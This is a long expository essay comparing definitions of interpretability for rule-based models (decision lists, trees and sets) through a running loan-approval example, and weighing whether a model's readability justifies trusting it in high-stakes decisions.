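# What "interpretable" means, and whether it justifies trust in rule-based models used for high-risk decisions

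## Rule-based models and the practice of relying on them because they can be read

A rule-based model predicts an outcome by applying IF-THEN rules to its input. A bank might use one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a hospital might use one to estimate which intensive care patients are likely to die. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules from records of past cases, and the model applies them to new ones. The main kinds are decision trees, decision lists and decision sets. A person can read a small one and work through it by hand, so researchers call these models interpretable. In medicine, credit and criminal justice, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm, people often cite interpretability as a reason to rely on the model.

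### Three ways of writing down the same decisions

A *feature* is one recorded property of a case, such as age or income. A *literal* is one condition on one feature, such as "income = yes" or "age over 40". A *rule* joins literals with AND and attaches a prediction. It *fires* on an input when all its literals hold. An *instance* is one input together with the model's prediction for it.

A small loan example has three yes/no features: *arrears* (the applicant is behind on an existing debt), *income* (the applicant has a regular income) and *home* (the applicant owns a home). That makes eight possible applicants. Here is a model for them in the form of a *decision list*, in which the rules stand in a fixed order and the first one that fires gives the prediction:

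1. IF arrears THEN refuse
2. IF income AND home THEN grant
3. IF income THEN grant
4. ELSE refuse

The last line is the *default rule*, which gives the prediction for anyone on whom no other rule fires. For an applicant who has no arrears, has an income and owns a home, rule 1 does not fire but rule 2 does, so the decision is to grant the loan. Because the rules are checked in order, rule 2 decides only for applicants on whom rule 1 does not fire, even though rule 2 does not mention arrears.

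A *decision tree* puts one question at each node, and each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. This tree starts with home ownership:

```
home?
  yes -> arrears?
           yes -> refuse
           no  -> income?
                    yes -> grant
                    no  -> refuse
  no  -> arrears?
           yes -> refuse
           no  -> income?
                    yes -> grant
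                    no  -> refuse
```

In a decision tree, the same applicant follows the branches "home: yes", "arrears: no" and "income: yes" to the outcome "grant". Every input follows exactly one path, so a tree doesn't need a rule order or a default.

A *decision set* has rules without an order:

- IF no arrears AND income THEN grant
- IF arrears THEN refuse
- Default: refuse

The first rule fires on the applicant, the second does not, and the decision is again to grant. The list, the tree and the set give the same decision for all eight applicants. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) calls two trees predictively equivalent when they give the same prediction on every possible input, and notes that the definition extends to any pair of models.

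Two rules in a set can apply to the same case. If the first rule above were "IF income THEN grant", an applicant with income and arrears would satisfy one rule for granting and another for refusing. *Decision Rules*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes several ways to resolve such conflicts: a majority vote among the rules that apply, a vote weighted by each rule's accuracy, or precedence for the rule with the most specific condition. The choice of method can change the decision, so the rules alone do not fully specify the model.

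The three kinds overlap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) treats a tree as a special decision set with one rule per path, in which exactly one rule fires on any input. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) relates trees to lists by counting the nodes at which both answers lead to further questions. A tree with no such nodes is a list. The loan tree has one, its first question.

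### How an algorithm arrives at the rules

Most tree-learning tools work greedily. The widely used library scikit-learn, documented in the user guide chapter *Decision Trees*, tries the available splits at a node and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. One common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, $H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the share of cases in the group with outcome $k$. Suppose a bank has ten past loans, five repaid and five not, which gives an impurity of 0.5. If four borrowers had arrears and none of them repaid, splitting on arrears gives a pure group of four and a group of six with one unpaid loan. The average impurity, weighted by group size, drops to about 0.17. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group.

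Rule learners often use *sequential covering*, in which they learn one rule, remove the cases it covers, and learn the next rule from what remains. A rule far down the list therefore describes only the cases that earlier rules did not cover, and may fit the full population badly.

Greedy choices may not produce the best tree overall. Finding that tree is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as difficult as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a fast method for any one of these tens of thousands of problems would yield a fast method for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

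One problem in this family is deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A program that does this is called a *SAT solver*. Fortnow points out that solvers can work well on the cases people care about even though the problem is hard in general, and researchers use them to check rule-based models. For example, to find out whether two rules can ever apply to the same applicant, they combine the rules' conditions into one formula. The solver either finds an applicant who satisfies both conditions or proves that none exists.

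### The A+ and its descendants

Siala and colleagues trace decision-tree learning to the 1970s. The expectation that people should be able to read a learned model is also old. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) cite Michalski, an early machine-learning researcher, who postulated that a computer generalising from examples should produce descriptions similar to those a human expert would give of the same things.

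The best-known assessment of decision trees is by Leo Breiman, a statistician who had helped to develop one of the standard methods for learning them. "On interpretability, trees rate an A+," he wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), but he gave them a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He supported the prediction grades with error rates. On a data set of handwritten ZIP-code digits, a single tree misclassified 17.1 per cent of the test cases and a forest 6.2 per cent.

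Breiman offered an anecdote to support the A+. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal cases in Colorado, grew a large decision tree from court records and explained it to the state's assembled judges. One split picked out District N, where cases took longer. Breiman did not comment on it, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another that the people in District N had been dragging their feet, as the judge had known all along.

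The judges could evidently read the tree, but the split showed only that cases in District N took longer. The judge who attributed this to slack colleagues already believed that explanation and did not get it from the tree. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), which concerns linear rather than rule-based models, similarly warns that practitioners may take a model's coefficients for evidence of causes. Breiman also found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. The judges might therefore have seen a different split if a few of the Colorado records had been missing.

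Rule-based models are still rated as highly interpretable despite these reservations. scikit-learn's guide gives "simple to understand and to interpret" as the first advantage of decision trees, and describes a tree as a white box whose results are easily explained by boolean logic. The guide also warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. A clinical paper, *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026), uses trees to describe which patients benefit from a treatment and calls them a "highly interpretable framework for clinical decision making". It adds that clinicians can compare a tree with their own reasoning without understanding the modelling behind it.

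Babbar and colleagues propose their falling trees for high-stakes settings in which the cases at greatest risk must come first. Their example tree predicts deaths in intensive care from the worst value of each measurement in a patient's first 24 hours. It places high-risk predictions near the top, so reaching them takes few questions. Cynthia Rudin, one of the co-authors, is a leading advocate of interpretable models for such settings. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) suggests using its method, GRANDE, for clinical decision support, credit scoring and fraud detection, on the grounds that these fields need both performance and interpretability. GRANDE combines many trees, so it belongs with the forests that Breiman gave an F for interpretability.

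Siala and colleagues, who criticize the practice, write that people use so-called interpretable models "ubiquitously" in high-risk machine learning and data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records. The papers above are proposals, so they don't show that hospitals depend on such models. They do show that researchers still treat readability as a qualification for high-risk work.

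Some descriptions call rule-based models interpretable only under certain conditions. *Decision Rules* calls rules "probably the most interpretable prediction models", provided that the features are intelligible, the conditions short and the rules few. The documentation of another software library, InterpretML's *Decision Tree*, describes only shallow trees as easy to interpret and warns that deeper ones quickly become unintelligible. On these accounts, a model is not interpretable just because it consists of rules or a tree.

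### What the label may promise

"Interpretable" can carry at least three promises, and they need different support.

In its weakest sense, "interpretable" means that a person can read the model, following its conditions for a given input to reach the same prediction as the computer. A person can easily do this with the loan list, tree and set, but may not be able to with a tree of several hundred nodes, even though each step is just as simple.

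A second promise is that reading a model explains its predictions, but models that agree about every applicant can give different reasons for the same decision. For the applicant with an income, a home and no arrears, the obvious *explanation by inspection* is the rule that fired or the path that the applicant took. The list gives "income and home", the tree gives "home, no arrears and income", and the set gives "no arrears and income". Whether each reason is correct, and whether it contains more than it needs, are questions of logic that being able to follow the model does not answer. In *No silver bullet* (2023), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that a good answer to "why this prediction?" is a set of features that guarantees the prediction, but would not if any feature were removed. They also argue that people cannot in general expect to find such an answer by inspecting the model.

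The promise that matters most to a bank or a hospital is that the model deserves reliance, but the wording of its rules cannot establish this. *Decision Rules* gives the example of a rule that predicts a high value for big houses in good locations. The rule covers 100 of 1,000 houses, and 85 of those 100 have a high value. It would read the same if only 40 did. To find the actual figure, someone has to compare the predictions with outcomes, preferably on cases the algorithm did not learn from. Even a good score does not show whether the model is fair or whether it suits the people the bank now applies it to.

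### Trust and trustworthiness

Arguments for readable models often appeal to "trust", a word used for both trust and trustworthiness. According to the review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. Both depend on the task. A doctor may reasonably trust a model to rank patients by risk but not to choose their treatment. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) stresses that either can occur without the other. Trust depends partly on the user's expertise and personality, which do not affect how good the model is.

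If people trust a model more when they can read it, that counts in the model's favour only if the added trust is deserved. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) calls it overtrust when users think a technology can do more than it can, distrust when they underestimate it, and calibrated trust when their attitude matches its trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues set a stricter test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where trust is *warranted* only if it results from trustworthiness, so that making the model more or less trustworthy would change how much people trust it.

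The two standards give different results when someone is right by luck. A loan officer might trust the four-line list because it is short and sounds sensible, and would trust an equally short list with worse rules just as much. If the list happens to be good, the officer's trust matches its quality but is unwarranted under the test of Jacovi and colleagues. The stricter test is more useful for readable models because a bad list can be as short and plainly worded as a good one.

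Writing in favour of interpretable models often moves between the two senses. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) first support such models by saying that transparency builds trust, especially in fields such as healthcare and finance, which is a claim about people's attitudes. They then say that trustworthiness requires high accuracy and few errors as well as interpretability, which is a claim about the model and much easier to defend.

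What can a loan officer, a doctor or a judge justifiably conclude about a rule-based model when told that it is interpretable? The answer depends partly on what researchers have meant by the word, and on whether the arguments that legibility justifies trust are sound. Proofs can settle whether the reasons people read off decision trees, decision lists and decision sets are correct for every possible input. Finding out how often those reasons are wrong in practice requires measurements on models that standard tools have learned from real data. Experiments can test whether people read such models accurately and rely on them more wisely as a result. Records from hospitals, lenders and courts provide evidence of what happens when real decisions depend on a readable model, and the law determines what explanation the people subject to those decisions can demand.

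## What "interpretable" has been taken to mean

Researchers have called models interpretable for decades without agreeing on what the word means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained that papers routinely claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term. He suggested that either everyone agreed on a definition but no one had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. Witnesses to a 2017 House of Lords review of AI also used the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably, according to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024).

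Definitions are easier to compare on the same cases, so take three models that a bank might use:

- *The loan list* is the four-line decision list already described.
- *The large rule set* is a decision set of 400 rules, each with two or three literals, over 30 yes/no features from a credit file. When the rules that fire disagree, the majority decides.
- *The score* gives an applicant 4 points for having no arrears, 3 for an income, 2 for savings, 1 for owning a home and 1 for long employment. The bank grants the loan at 6 points or more. Models of this kind, which add up weighted features, are called linear.

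### Lipton's four notions

Lipton responded to the confusion by separating several ideas that shared one name. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole of it at once and work through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. The loan list and the score easily meet this definition. The large rule set does not, because nobody can keep 400 rules in mind, and running one applicant through them at five seconds per rule takes more than half an hour. Lipton noticed that a decision tree can be too large to take in but still quick to use. A balanced tree with 512 endpoints is far too big to take in, yet any one applicant answers only nine questions.

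*Decomposability* means that each part of the model makes sense on its own, and the cases rank differently by this standard. Line 3 of the loan list, "IF income THEN grant", is misleading on its own because it applies only to applicants without arrears. A reader can understand any of the 400 rules alone, though each contributes only a vote. The score seems the most decomposable, since an income adds 3 points whatever else is true of the applicant. But Lipton warned against reading too much into weights. In his example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, if the bank added a sixth feature and retrained the score, the 3 points for income might change.

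*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that learned the model. For standard linear models, training provably converges to a single best solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. The greedy methods that build most trees and rule sets have no such guarantee, so a learned score is more transparent in this sense. If a bank employee wrote the loan list by hand, the notion doesn't apply.

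Lipton's remaining notion is *after-the-fact explanation*, which means explaining a prediction without showing how the model works. The explanation might be a sentence, a picture or a few similar past cases. Engineers can produce one for any of the three loan models and for a neural network, so this notion does not distinguish between them. It is also the sense in which people are interpretable. Lipton pointed out in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) that humans can explain their actions although they are neither transparent nor decomposable.

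These distinctions led Lipton to question the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of weights is harder to simulate than a compact network, and he thought an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be too. He blamed advocates and critics of interpretable machine learning equally for arguing without defining interpretability.

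### Definitions that depend on a person or a field

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition alone decides none of the three cases, because it doesn't specify which human is meant or how to tell whether that person has understood. The paper also proposed a way to evaluate interpretability, at three levels of effort.

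*Application-grounded* evaluation tests the model with its real users doing their real job. Loan officers would process applications with each of the three models, and a researcher might measure how many wrong decisions the officers caught. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but gives them a simpler task. A volunteer might see one applicant and have to predict what the model will decide, or name a change that would reverse the decision. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people, so the researcher measures a property of the model, such as the depth of a tree, as a stand-in for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this suitable mainly for kinds of model that studies with people had already validated.

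The levels can give different results. For example, volunteers might predict the score's decisions almost perfectly by adding up the points, while loan officers who use the score every day overlook a badly chosen weight.

Rudin, one of the researchers behind falling trees, doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she treats interpretability as specific to a domain. She says interpretable models are usually constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. One such constraint is *monotonicity*, which means that increasing a given feature can push the prediction in only one direction.

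Suppose the bank has two such requirements. Having an income must never count against an applicant, and nobody in arrears may get a loan. The loan list meets both. The score meets the first but not the second, because an applicant in arrears who has everything else gets 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 points and receives the loan. A person can't tell whether the large rule set complies by reading it, but a SAT solver could check. If it does comply, its 400 rules meet a requirement that the score's five weights fail. Rudin would hardly call the large rule set interpretable on that ground alone, since she also values models with few parts.

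Two later papers develop different sides of this view. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) favours a definition in which an industry's experts list their constraints, and a model counts as interpretable only if it satisfies all of them. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), which cites Rudin as its inspiration, defines the degree of interpretability by how well a particular person, whom it calls the judge, can understand the model's decisions from the model alone. A credit analyst and a first-time applicant can therefore rate the score's interpretability differently and both be right, whereas under the first definition two banks with the same policy must reach the same verdict.

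### Counting the parts

Counting a model's rules, literals or non-zero weights is much easier than running any of these tests. Researchers call the model *sparse* if the count is low. The usual justification is that people can handle only a few items at once; Rudin cites the psychologist George Miller's figure of about seven. By this measure, the loan list and the score are similarly interpretable and the large rule set is much less so, which fits most people's intuition.

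Counts are less reliable when the models differ in form, because it is unclear how many rules a weight is worth. The score can be rewritten as a decision set that refuses by default and grants in five situations:

- no arrears and income
- no arrears and savings
- no arrears, home and long employment
- income, savings and home
- income, savings and long employment

In this form it is about as long as the loan list. But another score might have 15 features worth 1 point each and a threshold of 8. One sentence describes that score completely, while writing it as rules for granting takes 6,435 rules, one for each way of choosing 8 features out of 15. A count therefore depends on the notation as well as the decisions.

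A count also doesn't reflect what the features mean. A model with two short rules is sparse even if nobody at the bank can identify the database fields they refer to.

### Finding the reason by hand

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, whose *No silver bullet* criticised explanations read off a model, base their definition on the explanation instead of the model's size. They call a model comprehensible if a person can find, by hand, a correct and minimal explanation of its prediction. Features that guarantee the prediction form a correct, or *sufficient*, explanation, which is *minimal* if none of them can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

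For the applicant with an income, a home and no arrears, the reason read off the loan list is "income and home". That reason is not sufficient, because someone with an income, a home and arrears is refused. Checking all eight possible applicants shows that "no arrears and income" guarantees the loan and that neither condition does so alone. Most people could work this out in a few minutes, so the list passes, but they could not simply read it off the list.

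Finding the reason is easier with the score. If the same applicant has no savings and no long employment, the total is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 points. To find the reason, we add the contributions from largest to smallest until the sum reaches 6 even if the other features contribute nothing. Since 4 + 3 = 7 is enough, the reason is again "no arrears and income", and the home is not needed. The same method works for any linear score, provided that each contribution is measured against the worst value the feature could have.

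A person cannot feasibly do this task by hand for the large rule set. To confirm that five features are sufficient, they would have to check that none of the more than 33 million combinations of values for the other 25 features changes the majority. Much smaller models can also fail, according to proofs about common kinds of trees and lists.

### Two routes to the same answer

Several researchers have tried to define interpretability mathematically. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) treats the model and the person as two information-processing systems. The model is interpretable by the person on a given input if the person can match each of the model's intermediate results to within a chosen tolerance. This can hold without the reverse being true, because the person may also have thoughts that match nothing in the model.

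Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, drop the comparison of steps and look only at where the reasoning ends up. They complain that earlier definitions gave designers no guidance on how to build an interpretable model. Their own definition, *inference equivariance*, starts from a small example about coloured zeros and ones. A model receives two numbers and returns a third, and a user guesses what they stand for: the first input means "is a one", the second "is red", and the output "is even". For the input (0, 0), the user can reach a conclusion by two routes:

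1. Run the model, which returns 1, and translate the result as "even".
2. Translate the input as "not a one, not red", and conclude from ordinary knowledge of numbers that the object is even.

If both routes give the same answer for every possible input, the model is interpretable to that user. In symbols, the condition is

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

where $m$ is the model, $\tau$ is the translation into the user's terms and $h$ is the user's own reasoning. For the loan list, a loan officer would look at each of the eight possible applicants, decide what the bank ought to do, and compare the answer with the list's.

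Interpretability is therefore relative to a user. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given the right translation and reasoning. Interpretability is also a matter of degree, because the two routes may agree on only some inputs. For example, an officer who believes that an income is enough agrees with the loan list on six of the eight applicants, but is wrong about the other two, who have both an income and arrears.

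A user who checks naively has to go through every possible input, because agreement on past cases doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of inputs. The loan list has 8 possible inputs, the score 32 and the large rule set more than a billion. The paper's example, an image of 100 black or white pixels, has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. The paper overstates this as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10<sup>80</sup>, but 10<sup>30</sup> inputs are still too many for anyone to check.

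The check provably takes less work under two conditions. A smaller set of concepts must contain all the information relevant to the prediction, and the translation must be *sound*, meaning that a word and its translation apply to the same objects. In the loan list, home ownership never affects the decision, so an officer who knows this needs to compare only the four combinations of arrears and income.

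The definition refers only to a model's inputs and outputs. The loan list, the loan tree and the small loan set make the same decisions, so under this definition they must be equally interpretable to a given user. Anyone who thinks one of them is easier to understand needs a further criterion. An appendix to the paper adds the requirement that users be able to follow the effect of changing a model's parameters, which makes the model's structure relevant again.

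It is also unclear what counts as the user's own reasoning. If an officer can work through all 400 rules by hand, then $h$ is a copy of $m$, and the large rule set passes just as the loan list does. If the officer has to rely on prior knowledge of lending, even a four-line list can fail because of one rule the officer did not expect. The example with the digits suggests that prior knowledge is meant, but the formal condition permits either reading.

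### What the 2026 papers added

The same group conceded part of this a year later. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, conclude that being able to predict a model's output is essential but not enough. They keep inference equivariance and add three further conditions. They call all four *symmetries*, a term for properties that survive some transformation:

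- *Information invariance*: the model keeps only the input information that the task needs.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's variables mean what the user's words mean.
- *Structural invariance*: the model belongs to a family that the user can reason about.

The last condition limits what may count as the user's reasoning. The paper's example is a model that responds when exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot represent this model, so it is not interpretable to the student, but it is interpretable to a researcher who can think in more kinds of functions. The student could represent the loan list, because it is equivalent to giving one point for having no arrears and one for having an income, and granting the loan at two points.

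Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as one way to achieve information invariance or to match a particular user, rather than as part of what interpretability means. They also explain why people hesitate to call a decision tree interpretable if it tests single pixels. The tree's structure is familiar, but "pixel 212 is dark" doesn't correspond to any concept people use.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts with a "bounded formal user", who has a vocabulary, a way of deciding when each word applies, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to this user only if it uses the words with the same meanings, its predictions depend on nothing outside the shared concepts, and it combines those concepts in ways the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions, one of the paper's examples, may be well defined even though no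 human can process it. A large set of rules is a harder case when each rule is short. The theory doesn't specify how many rules exceed a person's capacity, so whoever applies it has to supply that number.

Conditions this precise can be tested. In one test, three models that process images and text ranked pictures by how red they were. The models mostly disagreed with one another and departed substantially from the correct order, and two of them could change their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. A loan model would have the same kind of fault if a feature labelled "income" recorded only salaries paid into accounts at the lending bank.

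In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define interpretability differently, as a matter of a model's structure and not primarily of the particular numbers in it. Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable, they write, if the gravitational constant had a completely different value. They allow exceptions, such as a parameter of zero that makes part of a formula disappear. They use *explainability* for the ability to connect the model to existing knowledge of the subject.

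If "grant" and "refuse" were swapped throughout the loan list, it would lend to people in arrears and turn away applicants with an income and no arrears. In the physicists' terms, the reversed list would be just as interpretable as the original, and its absurdity would count as a failure of explainability. Under inference equivariance, it would not be interpretable to an officer who reasons from knowledge of lending.

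Gambhir and colleagues list shallow decision trees and simple linear models among the models that may be both interpretable and explainable. They compare interpretability to description length, roughly the number of symbols needed to specify a model, which suggests that the large rule set is less interpretable. But in slides for a talk, Gambhir (2025) described the test as whether a person can reproduce or approximate the model with little computation or low uncertainty, and called the scale subjective. By that test, if a dozen rules reproduced nearly all the decisions of the 400, someone who knew the dozen could claim to have interpreted most of the large set.

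### Whether one definition is possible

Barbiero and colleagues cite Kevin Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) for the claim that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. They connect this claim to the fact that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that a definition can mention the user and still be universal, just as a formula can hold for every value of a variable. They add that the lack of a formal definition has left the field fragmented and its terms ambiguous.

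The reply has a precedent in logic. Under a 1953 definition that *Foundations of Interpretable Models* takes as a model, one theory is interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second. The definition is fully general, but a theory can only be interpretable in some other theory, not on its own.

Barbiero and colleagues have something similar, and they concede a good deal to Murphy, because their four symmetries take the user's way of thinking as given. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes its definition as "not universal", and *The Standard Interpretable Model* says that different premises about the user produce different theories, much as different postulates produce different geometries. So the mathematics can be used to judge whether the loan list is interpretable only once someone has described the loan officer. A bank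 that advertises a model as "interpretable" is usually making a claim about the model alone, without describing a user.

### Words, purposes and facts

The definitions do not even put the three loan models in the same order:

| Test | Loan list | Large rule set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate the whole model | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Understand each part alone | Weak: later rules depend on earlier ones | Fair: each rule is readable but only casts a vote | Good, though weights depend on the other features |
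| Obey the bank's two requirements | Passes | Unknown until checked | Fails on arrears |
| Find a minimal sufficient explanation by hand | Passes with some work | Fails | Passes by a simple recipe |
| Compare every input with the user's answer | 8 comparisons | Over a billion | 32 comparisons |

Some of the disagreement is about words. The physicists and an officer who reasons from knowledge of lending can agree that the reversed loan list is easy to follow and that its decisions are the opposite of what a sensible lender would do. They may differ only on whether to call it "interpretable but not explainable" or "uninterpretable."

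More of the disagreement is about purposes. An auditor who wants to know whether any rule mentions an applicant's nationality can search the large rule set one rule at a time, because the set is decomposable. That doesn't help a refused applicant, who needs a correct reason for one decision. The head of lending may care most about whether the model ever breaks bank policy. No single ranking of models can serve all three people, because a model can be good for one and useless for another. In this respect Rudin and Murphy are right that the label means little until someone has said who will use the model and for what.

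Some questions remain even when everyone agrees on what "interpretable" means and what it is for. One is whether "income and home" guarantees the loan, and logic shows that it does not under any definition. Others are empirical, such as whether people make more mistakes with 400 rules than with five weights, and whether the number of rules predicts how many mistakes they make. Researchers who use the number of rules to measure interpretability assume that it does.

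## Arguments for and against trusting a model because it is interpretable

The best-known case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She compares two ways of giving a doctor, a judge or a loan officer an explanation. One is to train a *black box*, a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and then to build a second model that approximates the first and serves as its explanation. The other is to use a model that people can read in the first place. Her argument for readable models runs as follows:

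1. Explanations added to a black box are sometimes unfaithful, meaning that they do not match what the black box computes.
2. A readable model is its own explanation, and therefore a faithful one.
3. On structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and debts, a readable model is often as accurate as a black box.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use a readable model wherever one performs as well.

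Rudin also suggested turning the conclusion into a rule that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin's argument supports choosing a readable model over an unreadable one, but the readable model may still be bad. If every available loan model misjudges a third of applicants, for example, the bank should not rely on even a readable one.

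### Added explanations and built-in ones

Rudin supports her first premise by pointing out that an explanation model that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which those are. Even full agreement would not show that the explanation is correct. Suppose a black box refuses applicants because they are in arrears, and in the bank's records the people in arrears happen to be exactly those who do not own a home. The explanation "no home, so refuse" would match every past decision but cite a feature the black box never used.

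Rudin also makes a stronger claim, that added explanations "must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. This is true of an explanation meant to reproduce the whole model, but not of an explanation of one decision. For example, "any applicant with an income and no arrears gets the loan" is true of the loan list, although it doesn't describe how the list treats other applicants. It would also be true of a black box that made the same decisions, though much harder to prove. Rudin's argument depends only on the weaker claim that added explanations are sometimes unfaithful.

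Defenders of added explanations mostly accept that these explanations only approximate the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can still help clinicians understand how a black box behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on its use. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, would let a service robot give any plausible account of a surprising action, but they want the true reason when someone is investigating a failure or checking legal compliance. They warn that users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have received. In a 2026 article, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish the reason that moved an agent to act from a reason that would justify the act. They think a good explanation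 should supply the first, and that added explanations supply at most the second.

The second premise often gets less scrutiny. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) states without argument that small rule sets, shallow trees and sparse linear models can be "totally understood by showing themselves", though it concedes in a footnote that a rule-based model without size limits may be too complex to understand. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* warns that researchers have taken faithfulness for granted, including in models designed to be interpretable.

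Every model is faithful to itself, whether or not it is interpretable. Sheh and Monteath note that a printout of all the weights and activations in a neural network comes from the network's own decision process but is useless as an explanation. A user wants a reason for one decision, and someone has to extract that reason from the model. The obvious reason to read off the loan list, "income and home", does not guarantee the loan, even though the list is an accurate description of its own behavior.

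In an appendix, Rudin describes a kind of rule-based model from which the reason for a decision can be extracted more dependably. A lender using it refuses a loan if any rule applies and grants it otherwise. One rule might be "at least four bad past trades", and another "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The model may contain hundreds of rules, but the lender has to show a refused client only one that applied. That rule guarantees the refusal whatever else is in the file, because every rule leads to refusal and none can overturn another. The rule may still contain an unnecessary condition. A successful applicant gets no such short reason, because approval depends on none of the rules applying. Rudin assumes that lenders need to justify only refusals.

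### Does readability cost accuracy?

The argument depends largely on the premise that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. Rudin's evidence includes a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes and interpretable models performed equally well on the data, and an interpretable entry won a special prize. She also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by interpreting its results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, a benefit that comparing algorithms on a fixed data set does not measure.

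Rudin blames publishing habits for the impression that complex models are much better. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have an incentive to omit strong competitors or tune them badly.

Rudin also offers a technical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. For a given data set, the *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. When data are limited, many different models often fit about equally well, so this set may be large. If it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory, and she only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common.

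Even if a simple, accurate model exists, an algorithm still has to find it. Greedy methods, Rudin says, might use 200 conditions where 5 would do. She prefers to search for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the price of one more rule or condition. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. This problem is computationally hard, but Rudin reports that one method for rule lists solved it on a real data set in under a minute.

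On the loan list, this search would delete the rule "IF income AND home THEN grant", because the next rule grants the same loans without it. The applicant with an income, a home and no arrears would then get a loan under "IF income THEN grant". That rule would be a shorter explanation but still a wrong one, because an income does not guarantee a loan to someone in arrears. Making a model as small as possible removes some useless conditions but does not make every rule a correct explanation.

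The evidence supports the accuracy premise better for readable models in general than for rule-based ones. The prizewinner in the FICO competition was an additive model, which sums a contribution from each feature. Rudin's example from medical records compares deep neural networks with logistic regression, a linear method. The premise also does not cover images and text. A forest made far fewer errors than a single tree on Breiman's handwritten digits, but that data consisted of pixels rather than meaningful features. Savulescu and colleagues praise simple models where people can build them, but consider them hard to develop for text and images. For images, Rudin instead proposes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from, but they are not rule-based.

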